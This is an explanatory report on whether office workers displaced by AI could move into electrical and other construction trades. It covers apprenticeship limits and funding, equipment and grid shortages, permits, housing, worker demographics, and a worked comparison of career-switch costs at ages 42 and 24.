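Many states also limit how many apprentices a firm may have for each journey-level worker. If a state allows one apprentice for the first electrician and another for every three after that, a firm with four electricians can train two people. Under a one-to-one rule, it could train four. Such limits matter in construction, where 82 per cent of firms have fewer than ten employees. Sherwood says that many small contractors would be more likely to take part if the limits were looser, though her association does not want to abolish them. Loosening the limits too far would be dangerous, because an apprentice left alone with live wiring can be killed.

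Nationally, the limits matter less than contractors' complaints suggest. If the number of new apprentices doubled, there would still be about three journey-level electricians for every apprentice. But some firms and towns would run short of supervisors, and many experienced electricians work for employers that train nobody.

Classroom teaching would be a smaller obstacle than on-the-job training. An extra 115,000 apprentices would fill 4,600 classes of 25. At 144 hours a year per class, they would need about 660,000 hours of teaching a year. Fewer than 700 full-time instructors could provide that if each taught 1,000 hours. Finding even one instructor may be hard in a town where data centres are bidding up electricians' pay, and training centres also need workshops, wiring boards and tools. A modest amount of public money could cover these costs, but the government can't easily supply the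 four years of electrical work that each apprentice needs.

Even an employer that has the work may prefer to hire someone trained elsewhere, because a first-year apprentice slows down the electrician teaching them. The employer recovers that cost later, when the apprentice can do most of the job for 70 or 80 per cent of full pay. If a data-centre contractor then hires the apprentice away, the first employer has paid to train a competitor's worker.

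Union programmes deal with this by sharing the cost. Contractors pay into a common training fund for every hour their electricians work, so even those without apprentices contribute. This probably helps explain why union programmes have nearly 68 per cent of construction apprentices although only 11 per cent of construction workers belong to a union. Both figures come from *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* ("merit shop" means non-union), by Sherwood's association, Independent Electrical Contractors.

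The association argues that union programmes are "capacity-constrained" and that most future growth must come from non-union firms. It competes with the unions, but its argument has some support. JFF found that the number of non-union construction apprentices had grown by more than 17 per cent a year over the previous two years, though it was still only about 85,000. Sherwood complains that Nevada, Oregon and Washington can refuse a new programme unless it passes a "needs" test or pays the same wages as existing ones. Such rules slow expansion, but a wage rule also stops employers from using apprentices simply as cheaper labour.

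Federal statistics count apprentices but not applicants, so they don't show how many people union programmes turn away. Well-known programmes in large cities often have several applicants for each place, which suggests that a shortage of places, rather than of interest, limits the electrical trade there. A campaign telling people to learn a trade would attract more applicants for electrical apprenticeships without creating more places. In roofing, more than half of apprentices drop out, so the trade probably lacks people who want to stay more than it lacks places.

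### Attempts to speed things up

In April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to plan for a million new active apprentices. Officials now say the target is a million active apprentices by the end of his term, including people already enrolled. JFF expects about 850,000 active apprentices by 2030 if the current trend continues. If the country reached a million and construction kept its share of them, there would be about 134,000 more construction apprentices than in August 2026.

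A target for active apprentices can also reward slower training, because the total rises when people take longer to finish. The Labor Department has told programmes they no longer need to provide at least 2,000 hours of work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Losing Ground on Key Trump Jobs Initiative* (2026). The head of the sheet-metal workers' union, Michael Coleman, warned that this would put speed before skill. It may change little for electricians, because a state like Texas can still require 8,000 hours before granting a licence.

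The department is also paying employers to take on apprentices. One grant, for manufacturing, offers $3,500 per new apprentice. Bloomberg Government calculates that, at that rate, the new incentive programmes could pay for about 51,000 trainees, many of them outside construction. The $3,500 is about a ninth of the first-year wage in the example above. It could persuade an employer who was already close to hiring, but it won't create work for an employer who has none. The money comes out of an apprenticeship budget that Congress has held at $285 million.

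Pell grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, can now pay for short job courses as well as degrees. A course must last 8 to 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of instruction. That is too short to train an electrician, but Sherwood thinks it suits preparation for an apprenticeship. Better-prepared beginners might be less likely to quit in their first year. Course quality will matter, since a study reported by The Washington Times (2025) found that only 12 per cent of short certificates led to substantial pay rises.

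BlackRock's programme is one of the largest funded by a company. The asset manager has committed $100 million to reach 50,000 skilled-trades workers over five years, according to JFF. That comes to $2,000 per person, which could pay for tools, childcare or a preparatory course, but not for an apprentice's wages. Company funding probably does the most good when it comes with a job, which Meta promises.

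Giving people credit for skills they already have would shorten training without lowering standards. American programmes can already do this for people with relevant experience, and Australian apprentices move up when they can demonstrate a skill instead of after a fixed time (Third Way, *What Five Countries Can Teach America About Apprenticeships*). The staffing firm Kelly Services suggests that data centres recruit from telecommunications and electricity networks (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). With such credit, a network technician or former army electrician could save a year or more, but a claims clerk would get little credit beyond some of the classroom maths.

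Germany shows how large an apprenticeship system can become, with about 1.2 million apprentices, roughly six times as many per worker as the United States. In its dual system, an apprentice typically spends three or four days a week at a firm and the rest at a public vocational school, then takes an examination run by the local chamber of commerce or crafts. Even so, training an electrician takes three and a half years and depends on a firm offering a place. About three in ten training contracts end early, though many of those apprentices sign another. Germany also has a separate route for adults changing occupation, which usually takes about a third less time than a normal apprenticeship. The public employment service can pay for this training.

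## Do equipment, power and permits limit how many workers can be employed?

Shortages of equipment and power limit how many people can work on data centres, power plants and transmission lines. Buyers typically wait more than two years for a large transformer, and a leading maker of gas turbines is taking reservations for 2031. On other projects, high costs and expensive loans are bigger obstacles. But contractors blame delays on a lack of workers more often than on any other cause, so many projects would go faster with more electricians.

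### Complementary inputs

Electricians and transformers are complementary inputs, meaning that each is useful only with the other. A data centre can't use power from a high-voltage line without a transformer to change the voltage.

Suppose each new data centre in a region needs 50 workers for a year and one large transformer. The number the region can finish in a year is then the smaller of two quantities:

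data centres finished = min(workers ÷ 50, transformers delivered)

| Workers | Transformers | Data centres finished | Workers with nothing to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 700 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 700 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Going from 400 workers to 500 adds two data centres, because two transformers were unused for lack of crews. The next 200 workers add no more data centres until four more transformers arrive.

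Yury Dvorkin, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, says a company can put up a data centre or a power plant, "but it won't be powered because you cannot connect it ..." (quoted in Trapnell (2026), *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) describes completed transmission lines and substations left waiting. In such cases the builders have already done most of their work and earned their pay. The shortage reduces their work later if the owner postpones the next project.

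### Ways around a shortage

The example assumes fixed proportions and workers who can do nothing else. Real builders have more options, and the simplest is to order early. A data centre takes about two years to build, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), and a large transformer takes about 128 weeks to arrive. If a developer orders the transformer on the day construction starts, the finished building will be without power for about 24 weeks, a delay that ordering six months earlier would avoid. Some companies order much earlier. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell Microsoft the power from them.

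Contractors can also change the order of the work, finishing the cooling pipes first or starting on the next building, as the crews did in Abilene. If the whole site stops, an electrician can take a job at a hospital or repair wiring in houses. So an equipment shortage leaves people idle only if other employers nearby don't need them. In the example, if 150 of the 200 spare workers found other jobs, the transformer shortage would put 50 people out of work.

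Some equipment has substitutes. The Abilene campus, for example, has its own power plant, and building one creates work for pipefitters and electricians. Utilities can also put more load on their existing transformers by fitting sensors that show when a unit is cool enough to carry it. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, adds that more standard designs would let one transformer replace another.

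These options make a long lead time, the wait between ordering equipment and receiving it, less damaging than it sounds. In the long run, the amount of equipment factories deliver each year limits employment. If they deliver 100 transformers a year, builders can finish 100 data centres that each need one, whether customers waited one year or three. A steady supply would therefore keep existing crews busy without adding to them.

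### Transformers and switchgear

Before the pandemic, a large power transformer took 7 to 14 months to arrive (Fayyaz 2026, *24+ Month Lead Times*). *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the average wait at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Power Magazine reports that the wait was 128 weeks by the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. People were still quoting those two figures in August 2026.

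Newer reports are similar. In November 2026, Tuddenham put lead times at more than two years, and Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported that an order can take more than three years. Dunlop cites the consultancy PwC for waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Some of the disagreement comes from quoting the worst cases as if they were typical. A draft report by a federal advisory council, NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), instead presumed that 120 weeks was the extreme, although Wood Mackenzie gave it as the average. The typical wait seems to have more than doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then roughly levelled off.

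Smaller transformers are easier to get. Distribution transformers, which serve streets and shops, make up nearly 98 per cent of units, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles*. Power Magazine reports that they have become more available. Electricians who work on houses and small businesses are therefore much less likely to be waiting for a transformer than those who work on data centres.

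Switchgear (the switches, circuit breakers and fuses that control and protect a building's power supply) is also slow to arrive. Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* describes its delays as similar to those for transformers, but fewer figures are public. Demand is strong. Penrod (2026), in *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, reports that the equipment maker Hubbell sold over 80 per cent more to data centres in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while its sales to utilities slowed. Hubbell also expected a shortage of parts for electricity meters to end by December, so some shortages may not last for years.

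Makers build most large transformers to order. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, and each unit must pass high-voltage tests before it leaves the factory. The core needs a special steel that only one American mill produces. New factories take years to build. Hitachi Energy is spending $528 million on a plant in Mississippi, where construction was due to begin in late 2026 and production in 2029 (Kowalski (2026), *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). A maker that invests so much needs decades of orders, but the data-centre boom may be over by the time the plant opens.

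In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) forecast American shortages of transformers, converters and related equipment from 2027. By 2030, manufacturers would fail to meet 16 per cent of demand if electricity use grows moderately, and 28.5 per cent if it grows fast. Yao and Dvorkin estimated how much equipment the country will need each year, for growth and to replace old units, and compared the copper, steel and other material required with what they expect manufacturers to obtain.

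In the forecast, data centres run short of transformers first. Even with moderate growth, they go without half of those they need in 2027, partly because Yao and Dvorkin assume that grid transformers get scarce materials before data-centre equipment does. But Dvorkin told Tuddenham that in practice transformers will go first "to whoever can pay the highest premium". If so, data-centre builders will probably get more transformers than the forecast implies, and small utilities will get fewer. The shortage would then move some jobs between projects as well as eliminate others.

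The forecast may also be too pessimistic about copper, the first material to run short. Yao and Dvorkin assume that manufacturers get roughly their historical share of it, about 9,200 tonnes in 2030. That is well under 1 per cent of American copper use, so manufacturers could probably outbid other buyers for more. Factory space and trained staff may be harder to get, but manufacturers keep most data about them private, so the study uses materials as a stand-in.

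### Gas turbines

The wait for large gas turbines is even longer. In July 2026, the manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Its orders and reservations had nearly doubled to 116 GW, from 62 GW nine months earlier (GE Vernova, 2025).

GE Vernova (2026) planned to produce 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW by 2028 and 30 GW by 2030. At 20 GW a year, delivering 116 GW would take nearly six years. With the planned expansion, it would take until about 2031, which fits the dates the company is offering new customers. But some of the 116 GW is reservations, which customers could drop if the boom faded.

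Turbine blades have to survive extreme heat, and few suppliers can cast them. Manufacturers also remember the last boom, when American power companies ordered huge numbers of turbines around 2000 and then orders collapsed. After another slump, GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in 2017. Utility Dive reports that in October 2025 Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, still saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW a year. By July 2026 he had changed his mind, probably partly because of higher prices. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026) reports that the company expects its average price per kilowatt for 2026 to be nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2025.

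The turbine shortage limits how many people can work on building gas-fired power plants, and training builders sooner wouldn't make the turbines arrive earlier. Installing the extra 10 GW of turbines a year that GE Vernova plans to make by 2030 would take about 60,000 builders, at CSIS's ratio of 6 person-years per megawatt. They would be spread across the many countries where the company has customers.

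### Grid connections

A project with all its equipment still needs permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, found that power projects completed in 2023 had typically requested a connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Data centres apply separately, as users of power. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned that the biggest new data centres could wait up to seven years to be connected.

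Before connecting a large project, the grid operator must study whether existing lines can carry the load and who should pay for new ones. If one applicant drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Dropouts are common because developers often apply in several places and build in only one. Only about a fifth of the power projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 had been completed by the end of 2023. In 2023 federal regulators ordered operators to study projects in groups and favour those most ready to build. The change should reduce paperwork, but new lines and substations will still need transformers.

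Upgrading the grid would itself employ many electricians and line workers. Tuddenham reports that JPMorgan Chase estimates the grid needs about $1 trillion of investment through 2035. That is more than $100 billion a year, about the rate at which companies were spending on data-centre construction in October 2026, though much of the cost is for equipment.

### Permits and local opposition

Most buildings need permission from a local authority, and inspectors must approve the work at several stages. Plasterers can't close a wall until an inspector has seen the wiring, so a shortage of inspectors can hold up a full crew. Large projects on federal land or with federal funding may also need an environmental impact statement. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that these statements took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. The requirement affects long transmission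 lines far more than ordinary buildings.

Opposition to data centres is growing, as the ballot results of November 2026 showed. Residents object to their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Dunlop reports that the average household paid 18.19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first eight months of 2026, nearly 7 per cent more than a year earlier. Data centres are only one of several causes of the increase, but they are easy for voters to oppose.

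By early 2025, local opposition had blocked $18 billion of data-centre projects and delayed $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns. A delay of unknown length can be nearly as bad as a cancellation for a contractor deciding whether to take on an apprentice for four years.

### Costs, loans and tariffs

Outside data centres, money is a more common obstacle than equipment. In the Associated General Contractors of America's summer 2026 survey, 55 per cent of firms reported that at least one project other than a data centre had been cancelled, postponed or cut back in the previous six months. Rising costs were the most common reason, named by 34 per cent of firms, followed by financing that was unavailable or too expensive, at 27 per cent. Only 13 per cent named long or uncertain completion times, the reason most likely to reflect a shortage of equipment or workers.

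In an earlier survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, *Contractors Have ‘Dampened’ Expectations For 2026*, 63 per cent of firms reported that an owner had postponed or cancelled a project, most often for lack of funding or affordable loans. The fall from 63 to 55 per cent may not mean that conditions have improved, because the later question left out data centres.

More workers would revive some of these projects if the extra supply of labour lowered wages. If wages are a third of the cost of building a hospital, a 10 per cent fall in pay would cut that cost by about 3 per cent. An increase in the interest rate from 5 to 6 per cent on a 30-year loan for the hospital would raise the yearly payments by 12 per cent. Retraining would therefore do little for projects that high interest rates have stopped, and any help it gave them would depend on lower pay for tradespeople.

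Tariffs raise costs but don't stop many projects by themselves. About 70 per cent of firms in the earlier survey said tariffs had affected them, and 40 per cent had raised their bids in response. By summer 2026, only 10 per cent linked a cancelled or reduced project to tariffs, down from 16 per cent in 2025. Tariffs could do more damage to the supply of transformers, because the United States imports most of its large ones. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* warned that tariffs might undo a slight improvement in lead times. In Yao and Dvorkin's high-growth forecast, a 70 per cent cut in materials from less predictable trading partners raises the transformer shortfall in 2030 from 14.5 to 25 per cent, but most tariffs would cause much less disruption than such a cut.

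### Housing

Housing could employ far more tradespeople without any large transformers or turbines. Its main limits are interest rates and land-use rules.

A 30-year mortgage of $350,000 costs about $1,480 a month at 3 per cent interest, roughly the rate in 2021, and about $2,210 at 6.5 per cent, which is about 50 per cent more. When rates rise that much, fewer people can afford a new house, so builders start fewer of them, even if many carpenters are looking for work.

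Land-use rules limit construction most where homes are expensive. Many American cities reserve most of their residential land for detached houses, so a builder can't replace one house with six flats even if buyers would pay for all six. Auckland, New Zealand, relaxed such rules in 2016 to allow denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land, and the number of new homes approved each year roughly doubled within five years. Researchers disagree about how much of that growth the reform caused, because demand for homes was already strong.

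If a comparable change in the United States led to 300,000 more homes a year, at a construction cost of $300,000 each, construction spending would rise by $90 billion a year. At ABC's ratio of 3,450 jobs per billion dollars, that would support about 310,000 jobs, nearly the same as Goldman's estimate for data centres. Estimates of the national housing shortage run from about 1.5 million homes to more than 5 million, so the work could last for years. But the change would depend on thousands of local councils, and many of their voters are homeowners who don't want their neighbourhoods to change.

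### Which limit matters most?

The contractors' survey asked what had delayed firms' projects, and firms could give several answers.

| Cause of delay | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Shortage of their own or subcontractors' workers | 42% |
| Shortage or long lead time of electrical equipment | 29% |
| Owner's order to stop or redesign | 28% |
| Government delays, such as missing approvals or inspectors | 26% |
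| Shortage or long lead time of other materials and equipment | 26% |
| No significant delays | 26% |

This is good evidence that labour often delays projects, but weaker evidence that labour matters more than equipment, because the survey splits equipment and materials into two answers. The share of firms with either kind of delay could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if the same firms gave both answers, to 55 per cent, if no firm gave both, which is well above the figure for labour.

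The table also counts delays without showing how long they lasted. Suppose a lack of workers delays four projects by two weeks each, and late switchgear delays three projects by twenty weeks each. Labour would rank first, even though it caused eight weeks of delay in total and switchgear caused sixty. One cause can also lead to another. If a transformer arrives six months late, the electricians may have left for another site, and the contractor may then report a shortage of workers.

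The survey also misses delays to projects that don't yet have a contractor, such as a data centre waiting five years for a grid connection. It therefore probably understates the effect of grid connection delays, and it can't show how many more people would have jobs if any one obstacle were removed.

Even so, labour seems to be the tighter limit on many projects already under way. Firms that work on data centres said their most common challenge was finding workers or subcontractors, even though data centres need more electrical equipment than almost any other type of building. Data centre customers can usually afford to order equipment early and pay extra for it, so additional qualified electricians would get these buildings finished sooner. Extra workers would also speed up repairs, since a plumber needs little more than tools, a van and some pipe.

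Extra workers for power plants without turbines or data centres without a grid connection would have to wait or find other jobs. The hospitals and offices that owners have cancelled need cheaper loans or lower costs before they can go ahead. A displaced worker who trains for this kind of work depends on decisions by manufacturers, utilities and lenders as well as on their own effort.

### Jobs making the equipment

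Equipment shortages also create some jobs. Utility Dive reports that GE Vernova added hundreds of factory workers to reach an output of 20 GW a year. Transformer makers need people to wind coils, weld tanks and run tests, and can train many of them on the job in months. For some displaced workers, that would be a quicker move than an apprenticeship, but only if they live near a factory. Much of the work is abroad because the country imports so many of its transformers.

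At CSIS's ratio, installing 20 GW of generating capacity takes about 120,000 person-years of work, so a few hundred extra workers in a turbine factory can make tens of thousands of construction jobs possible.

Equipment may limit employment less than it does now by the time someone who starts an electrician's apprenticeship in 2027 qualifies. Hitachi's plant should be open by then, and GE Vernova should be making 50 per cent more turbines than in 2026. But a contractor whose transformer won't arrive until 2029 may have no site to train that apprentice on in 2027.

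## Would displaced office workers take trade jobs, and could they do them?

Most displaced office workers are unlikely to move into the trades, although some would do well there. Clerical workers could often earn more as qualified electricians than they do now, but most are women and many are over 55, and few people in either group enter the trades. Higher-paid professionals can usually move into other work more easily, and many would earn permanently less in the trades. Switching makes much more sense for people in their twenties.

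### Who does each kind of work

BLS, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, publishes the sex and age of workers in each occupation. The table uses its figures for 2025.

| Occupation | Women | Median age | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 92% | 47.9 | 34% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 83% | 49.8 | 40% |
| General office clerks | 81% | 41.8 | 26% |
| Customer service representatives | 65% | 37.0 | 18% |
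| Carpenters | 3% | 41.5 | 21% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 3% | 40.2 | 18% |
| Electricians | 4% | 39.6 | 18% |

The people most likely to enter a trade today are men under 45, but men aged 20 to 44 hold only about 18 per cent of office and administrative support jobs, based on BLS figures by age and sex. Men hold a larger share of jobs in some other occupations exposed to AI, such as programming.

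Becoming an electrician would raise pay for some office workers and cut it for others. In May 2024, median pay was about $43,000 for customer service representatives and $49,000 for bookkeeping clerks, well below the electricians' median of $63,190. Accountants, with a median of about $82,000, and software developers, at more than $130,000, would take large pay cuts. Electricians earn more than the typical American worker, but Data USA put their average pay in 2024 at $68,790, about $1,000 below the average for all occupations. Highly paid professionals, many of whom do work that AI can also do, raise that overall average.

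About one in ten electricians has a bachelor's degree, while most accountants and software developers have one. A degree doesn't prevent anyone from becoming an electrician, but it adds little to an electrician's pay.

### Why so few women work in the trades

Clerical work became women's work in the early twentieth century, when employers hired large numbers of educated young women as typists, often for less than they paid men. Its regular daytime hours still suit many people who look after children.

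Women are still rare in the trades. *Numbers Matter* (2026), from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, estimates that 365,070 women worked in construction and extraction occupations in 2025. They made up 4.3 per cent of workers in those occupations, the same share as in 2024, after several years of rapid growth. About 11.6 million women work in office support, so if just over 3 per cent of them moved to construction, the number of women there would double.

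Physical strength, the usual explanation, can't account for most of the gap. According to BLS, women are 25 per cent of the workers who move freight and stock by hand, which involves lifting all day, and 49 per cent of those who assemble electrical and electronic equipment in factories, but only 3.5 per cent of electricians. Strength may matter more in a trade like roofing, where women are less than 1 per cent of workers.

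Recruitment probably matters more. Contractors often hire by word of mouth, and when nearly everyone on a site is a man, most of the people they recommend are men too. Work on site often starts before nurseries open. Research on apprentices suggests that harassment and discrimination drive out some of the women who start. Nobody has reliably measured how much each of these contributes.

Women's share of construction work has risen slowly despite official pressure. In 1978 the federal government set a goal that women should work 6.9 per cent of the hours on federal construction contracts. Their share of construction jobs is still well below that, and in January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the order behind the goal. Most clerical workers are women, so a retraining campaign that recruited in the usual way would miss most of them.

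### Who has the means to adapt

Losing a job costs some people far more than others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated which workers could best cope with it. They scored 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 per cent of the American workforce, on four characteristics:

- the typical worker's savings, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt
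- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other jobs, especially growing ones
- how many jobs there are per square mile where these workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

For each characteristic, they calculated how many standard deviations the occupation was above or below average. They averaged the four results with equal weight and converted the average into a percentile. A score of 75 means that the occupation's average worker is better placed than 75 per cent of American workers.

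Manning and Aguirre then compared these scores with exposure to AI. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as financial analysts (who scored 99) and web developers (97). Another 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter for capacity, including secretaries (14) and general office clerks (22). Women make up 86 per cent of those 6.1 million, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), so only about 850,000 are men.

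These results complicate the advice to learn a trade. A financial analyst with savings, in a city with many employers, can usually wait for another professional job. A 58-year-old secretary needs a new occupation more, but she has less money to live on while she trains and fewer years in which to benefit. Earlier research reviewed by Manning and Aguirre found that older people who lost their jobs were less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation. Displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were also 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44.

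The scores describe whole occupations, and some individual secretaries have ample savings. The scores are also based on studies of past job losses, when most other office employers were still hiring. If AI reduced hiring across many professions at once, the analyst's high score would be less reassuring, and a trade might look more attractive.

Displaced office workers may also live far from new construction jobs. In 90 per cent of the 927 urban areas that Manning and Aguirre studied, between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent of workers were in these vulnerable jobs. The highest shares were in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Data-centre construction is far more concentrated, so a displaced clerk in Frankfort, Kentucky, can't count on finding any nearby. Plumbing and electrical repair jobs are more evenly spread, because every town has pipes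 and wiring to maintain.

### How far an office is from a building site

Economists measure the distance between two occupations by comparing the skills each one uses. Manning and Aguirre use ratings from O*NET, a federal database that records how important each skill and activity is in each job. They calculate the cosine similarity between two occupations' lists of ratings, which is close to 1 when the jobs use the same skills in similar proportions and lower when the proportions differ.

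The ratings below are invented to show how this works with three skills.

| Occupation | Writing | Arithmetic | Repair | Similarity to claims clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 80 | 60 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Receptionist | 70 | 50 | 15 | 0.997 |
| Electrician | 30 | 60 | 90 | 0.61 |

The clerk and the electrician need arithmetic equally, but they differ so much on the other two skills that the jobs are far apart. To find how transferable an occupation's skills are overall, Manning and Aguirre average its similarity to all other occupations, giving more weight to those that employ more people or are growing:

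transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth rate)) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + growth rate))

A worker with a high average may still be poorly suited to a trade. Marketing managers, for example, may have skills that are useful in many other offices but don't help with wiring.

Other researchers link occupations by the activities they share. In the network that *AI and jobs* (2025) describes, a shared activity counts for more if few other jobs involve it, so two jobs that both require wiring are closer than two that both require answering emails. The review also points out that office workers' skills connect them to many other jobs, but if AI reduces those jobs too, office workers lose their easiest moves.

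The skills that expose a job to AI are often the ones trades use least. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks British jobs by exposure to generative AI. Lower managerial, associate professional and clerical workers are at the 65th percentile on average, while a group that combines skilled trades with personal services and sales is at the 29th. Much of the difference comes from jobs built around long-form reading and writing. An office worker who wants a job less exposed to AI must therefore usually give up using the skills that earned their salary.

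In practice, people rarely move that far. Using German records, the economists Gathmann and Schönberg found in 2010 that people who change occupation tend to choose one with similar tasks, increasingly so as they gain experience. There are no regular American statistics on how many people move from office jobs to trades, but apprenticeship records give some idea. Srikanth and colleagues found 2,084 apprentices with bachelor's degrees who had started over ten and a half years, or about 200 a year. Many office workers have no degree, so the number of career changers is higher, but it would have to grow enormously to matter nationally.

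How well workers' skills transfer to a new job also affects their pay. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which displaced workers lost 1 to 4 per cent less of their earnings for each additional 10 percentage points of skill transferability. In another study they review, people who moved to jobs demanding more skill were earning as much within seven years as they otherwise would have, while those who moved to jobs demanding less skill never caught up. Trade jobs don't fit neatly into either category because they demand a lot of skill, but mostly skill that office workers have yet to learn.

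### What the move costs at 42 and at 24

Suppose a 42-year-old office supervisor loses a job that paid $60,000 and starts a four-year electrical apprenticeship. Her pay follows the earlier example for apprentices, then reaches the median for electricians in year 5. A 24-year-old customer service representative who earned $42,000 starts the same day.

The last three columns show how far ahead or behind each person is in total by the end of the year. The supervisor appears twice, compared first with her old salary and then with another office job at $48,000, because displaced workers usually can't return to their old salary. The $48,000 is a 20 per cent pay cut, the average loss for displaced graduates in one American study that Manning and Aguirre cite.

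| Year | Pay in the trade | Age 42, against $60,000 | Age 42, against $48,000 | Age 24, against $42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31,600 | −$28,400 | −$16,400 | −$10,400 |
| 2 | $37,900 | −$50,500 | −$26,500 | −$14,500 |
| 3 | $44,200 | −$66,300 | −$30,300 | −$12,300 |
| 4 | $50,600 | −$75,700 | −$27,700 | −$3,700 |
| 5 | $63,200 | −$72,500 | −$12,500 | +$17,500 |
| 6 | $63,200 | −$69,300 | +$2,700 | +$38,700 |

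Compared with staying on her old salary, the supervisor is $75,700 behind when she qualifies and then gains only $3,200 a year. She would still be about $15,000 behind at 65 and would break even just before 70. Compared with taking the $48,000 job, she would break even at 47. If AI had left her with no office job at all, she would be better off from her first pay packet. Whether the apprenticeship makes sense for her therefore depends mostly on what other work she could get.

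The younger worker recovers the loss early in the fifth year, at 28. Even if the office salary would have grown by 2 per cent a year above inflation, the apprenticeship would have paid off by the end of that year.

Someone who had earned $100,000 would be worse off every year, because a qualified electrician's median pay is $37,000 less. If the supervisor earned $90,000 at a data centre once she qualified, she would make up the loss against her old salary before she was 49. But she would not qualify until about 2031, when there may be fewer data-centre jobs.

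The example leaves out overtime, tools, health insurance and any months spent waiting for a place. It also assumes that she finishes, and only about half of construction apprentices do. If she quit after two years, she would have no licence and be $26,500 worse off than in the $48,000 job. The first year would be hard for a family with a mortgage, since her pay would be little more than half what it had been.

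Changing careers has personal as well as financial drawbacks. Kiplinger contributor Wangers argues that professional work shapes people's routines and social identity, and that white-collar workers who lose their jobs are unusually likely to blame themselves. She offers no figures, but these factors may help explain why many more people say they would switch than actually do.

In a 2025 report by the job site FlexJobs, 62 per cent of white-collar workers said they would leave the office for a trade if it meant better stability and pay. In *This talent CEO says laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300K*, Angelo (2026) takes this as a sign that office workers are increasingly willing to switch. But the question assumes better pay, which many professionals wouldn't get, and saying yes in a survey is much easier than accepting a first-year apprentice's wage.

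### Physical work, travel and early quitting

Electricians spend much of the day standing, kneeling or on ladders, and may have to lift parts weighing 50 pounds (23 kg). They also need to tell coloured wires apart, which rules out some people with colour-blindness. Many fit people in their forties can do this work, but doing it for another twenty years is harder, particularly for someone who already has bad knees or a bad back.

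Construction work is also more dangerous than office work. In 2023, about 9.6 of every 100,000 full-time construction workers died from injuries at work, compared with 3.5 across all industries. Construction had about 2.3 recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers, while finance and insurance had well under one.

Construction workers miss less work through illness or injury than office support workers, but this is poor evidence that construction is easy on the body. According to BLS, 2.1 per cent of full-time construction and extraction workers were absent for these reasons in an average week of 2025, compared with 2.8 per cent of office support workers. These rates count a cold in the same way as a broken leg, and the construction figure leaves out people whose injuries have forced them to leave the industry. Workers without sick pay may also turn up when they are ill.

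Travel can be a bigger change than the work. An accountant goes to the same office every day, but an electrician may work at a new site every few months. Some of the crews in Abilene came from the other side of the country. A parent who has to collect a child at five o'clock may not be able to take a job at a site two hours away.

Many newcomers learn what the job involves only after they start, which helps explain why 83 per cent of firms in the survey by the Associated General Contractors of America had lost new field staff within 90 days. The reason firms gave most often was mistaken expectations, followed by physical demands and then travel or schedules. The survey doesn't show how likely an individual recruit is to quit.

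Displaced office workers might have some advantages over other recruits. In the same survey, 36 per cent of firms had trouble hiring because candidates lacked requirements such as a driving licence, a work permit or a clean background check, and 30 per cent because candidates failed drug tests. Most former office workers would meet these requirements. They would learn more about the work by spending a few days on a site before committing than from any advertisement.

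### Young people who start in a trade

Interest in the trades is growing fastest among people who don't have office careers. About one in four members of Generation Z is seriously considering or pursuing a trade, according to research that Angelo cites from SupplyHouse, which sells plumbing and heating parts and would benefit if more people entered the trades. Quartz reports that Google searches for "trade school for adults" more than doubled between early 2023 and 2025, and that applications to some short plumbing and HVAC courses rose by 10 to 30 per cent. Enrolment at vocational colleges was already growing quickly in 2023.

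Fewer people have actually gone into the work. Quartz puts the share of Americans employed in skilled trades at about 13 per cent, roughly the same as before, and the number of new apprentices has recently fallen.

BLS found that 11.9 per cent of employed men aged 20 to 24 had construction or extraction jobs in 2025, compared with 9.6 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. One year's figures can't show whether this is because more of the younger generation are choosing trades or because some young men work as labourers for a few years and then leave, as they always have.

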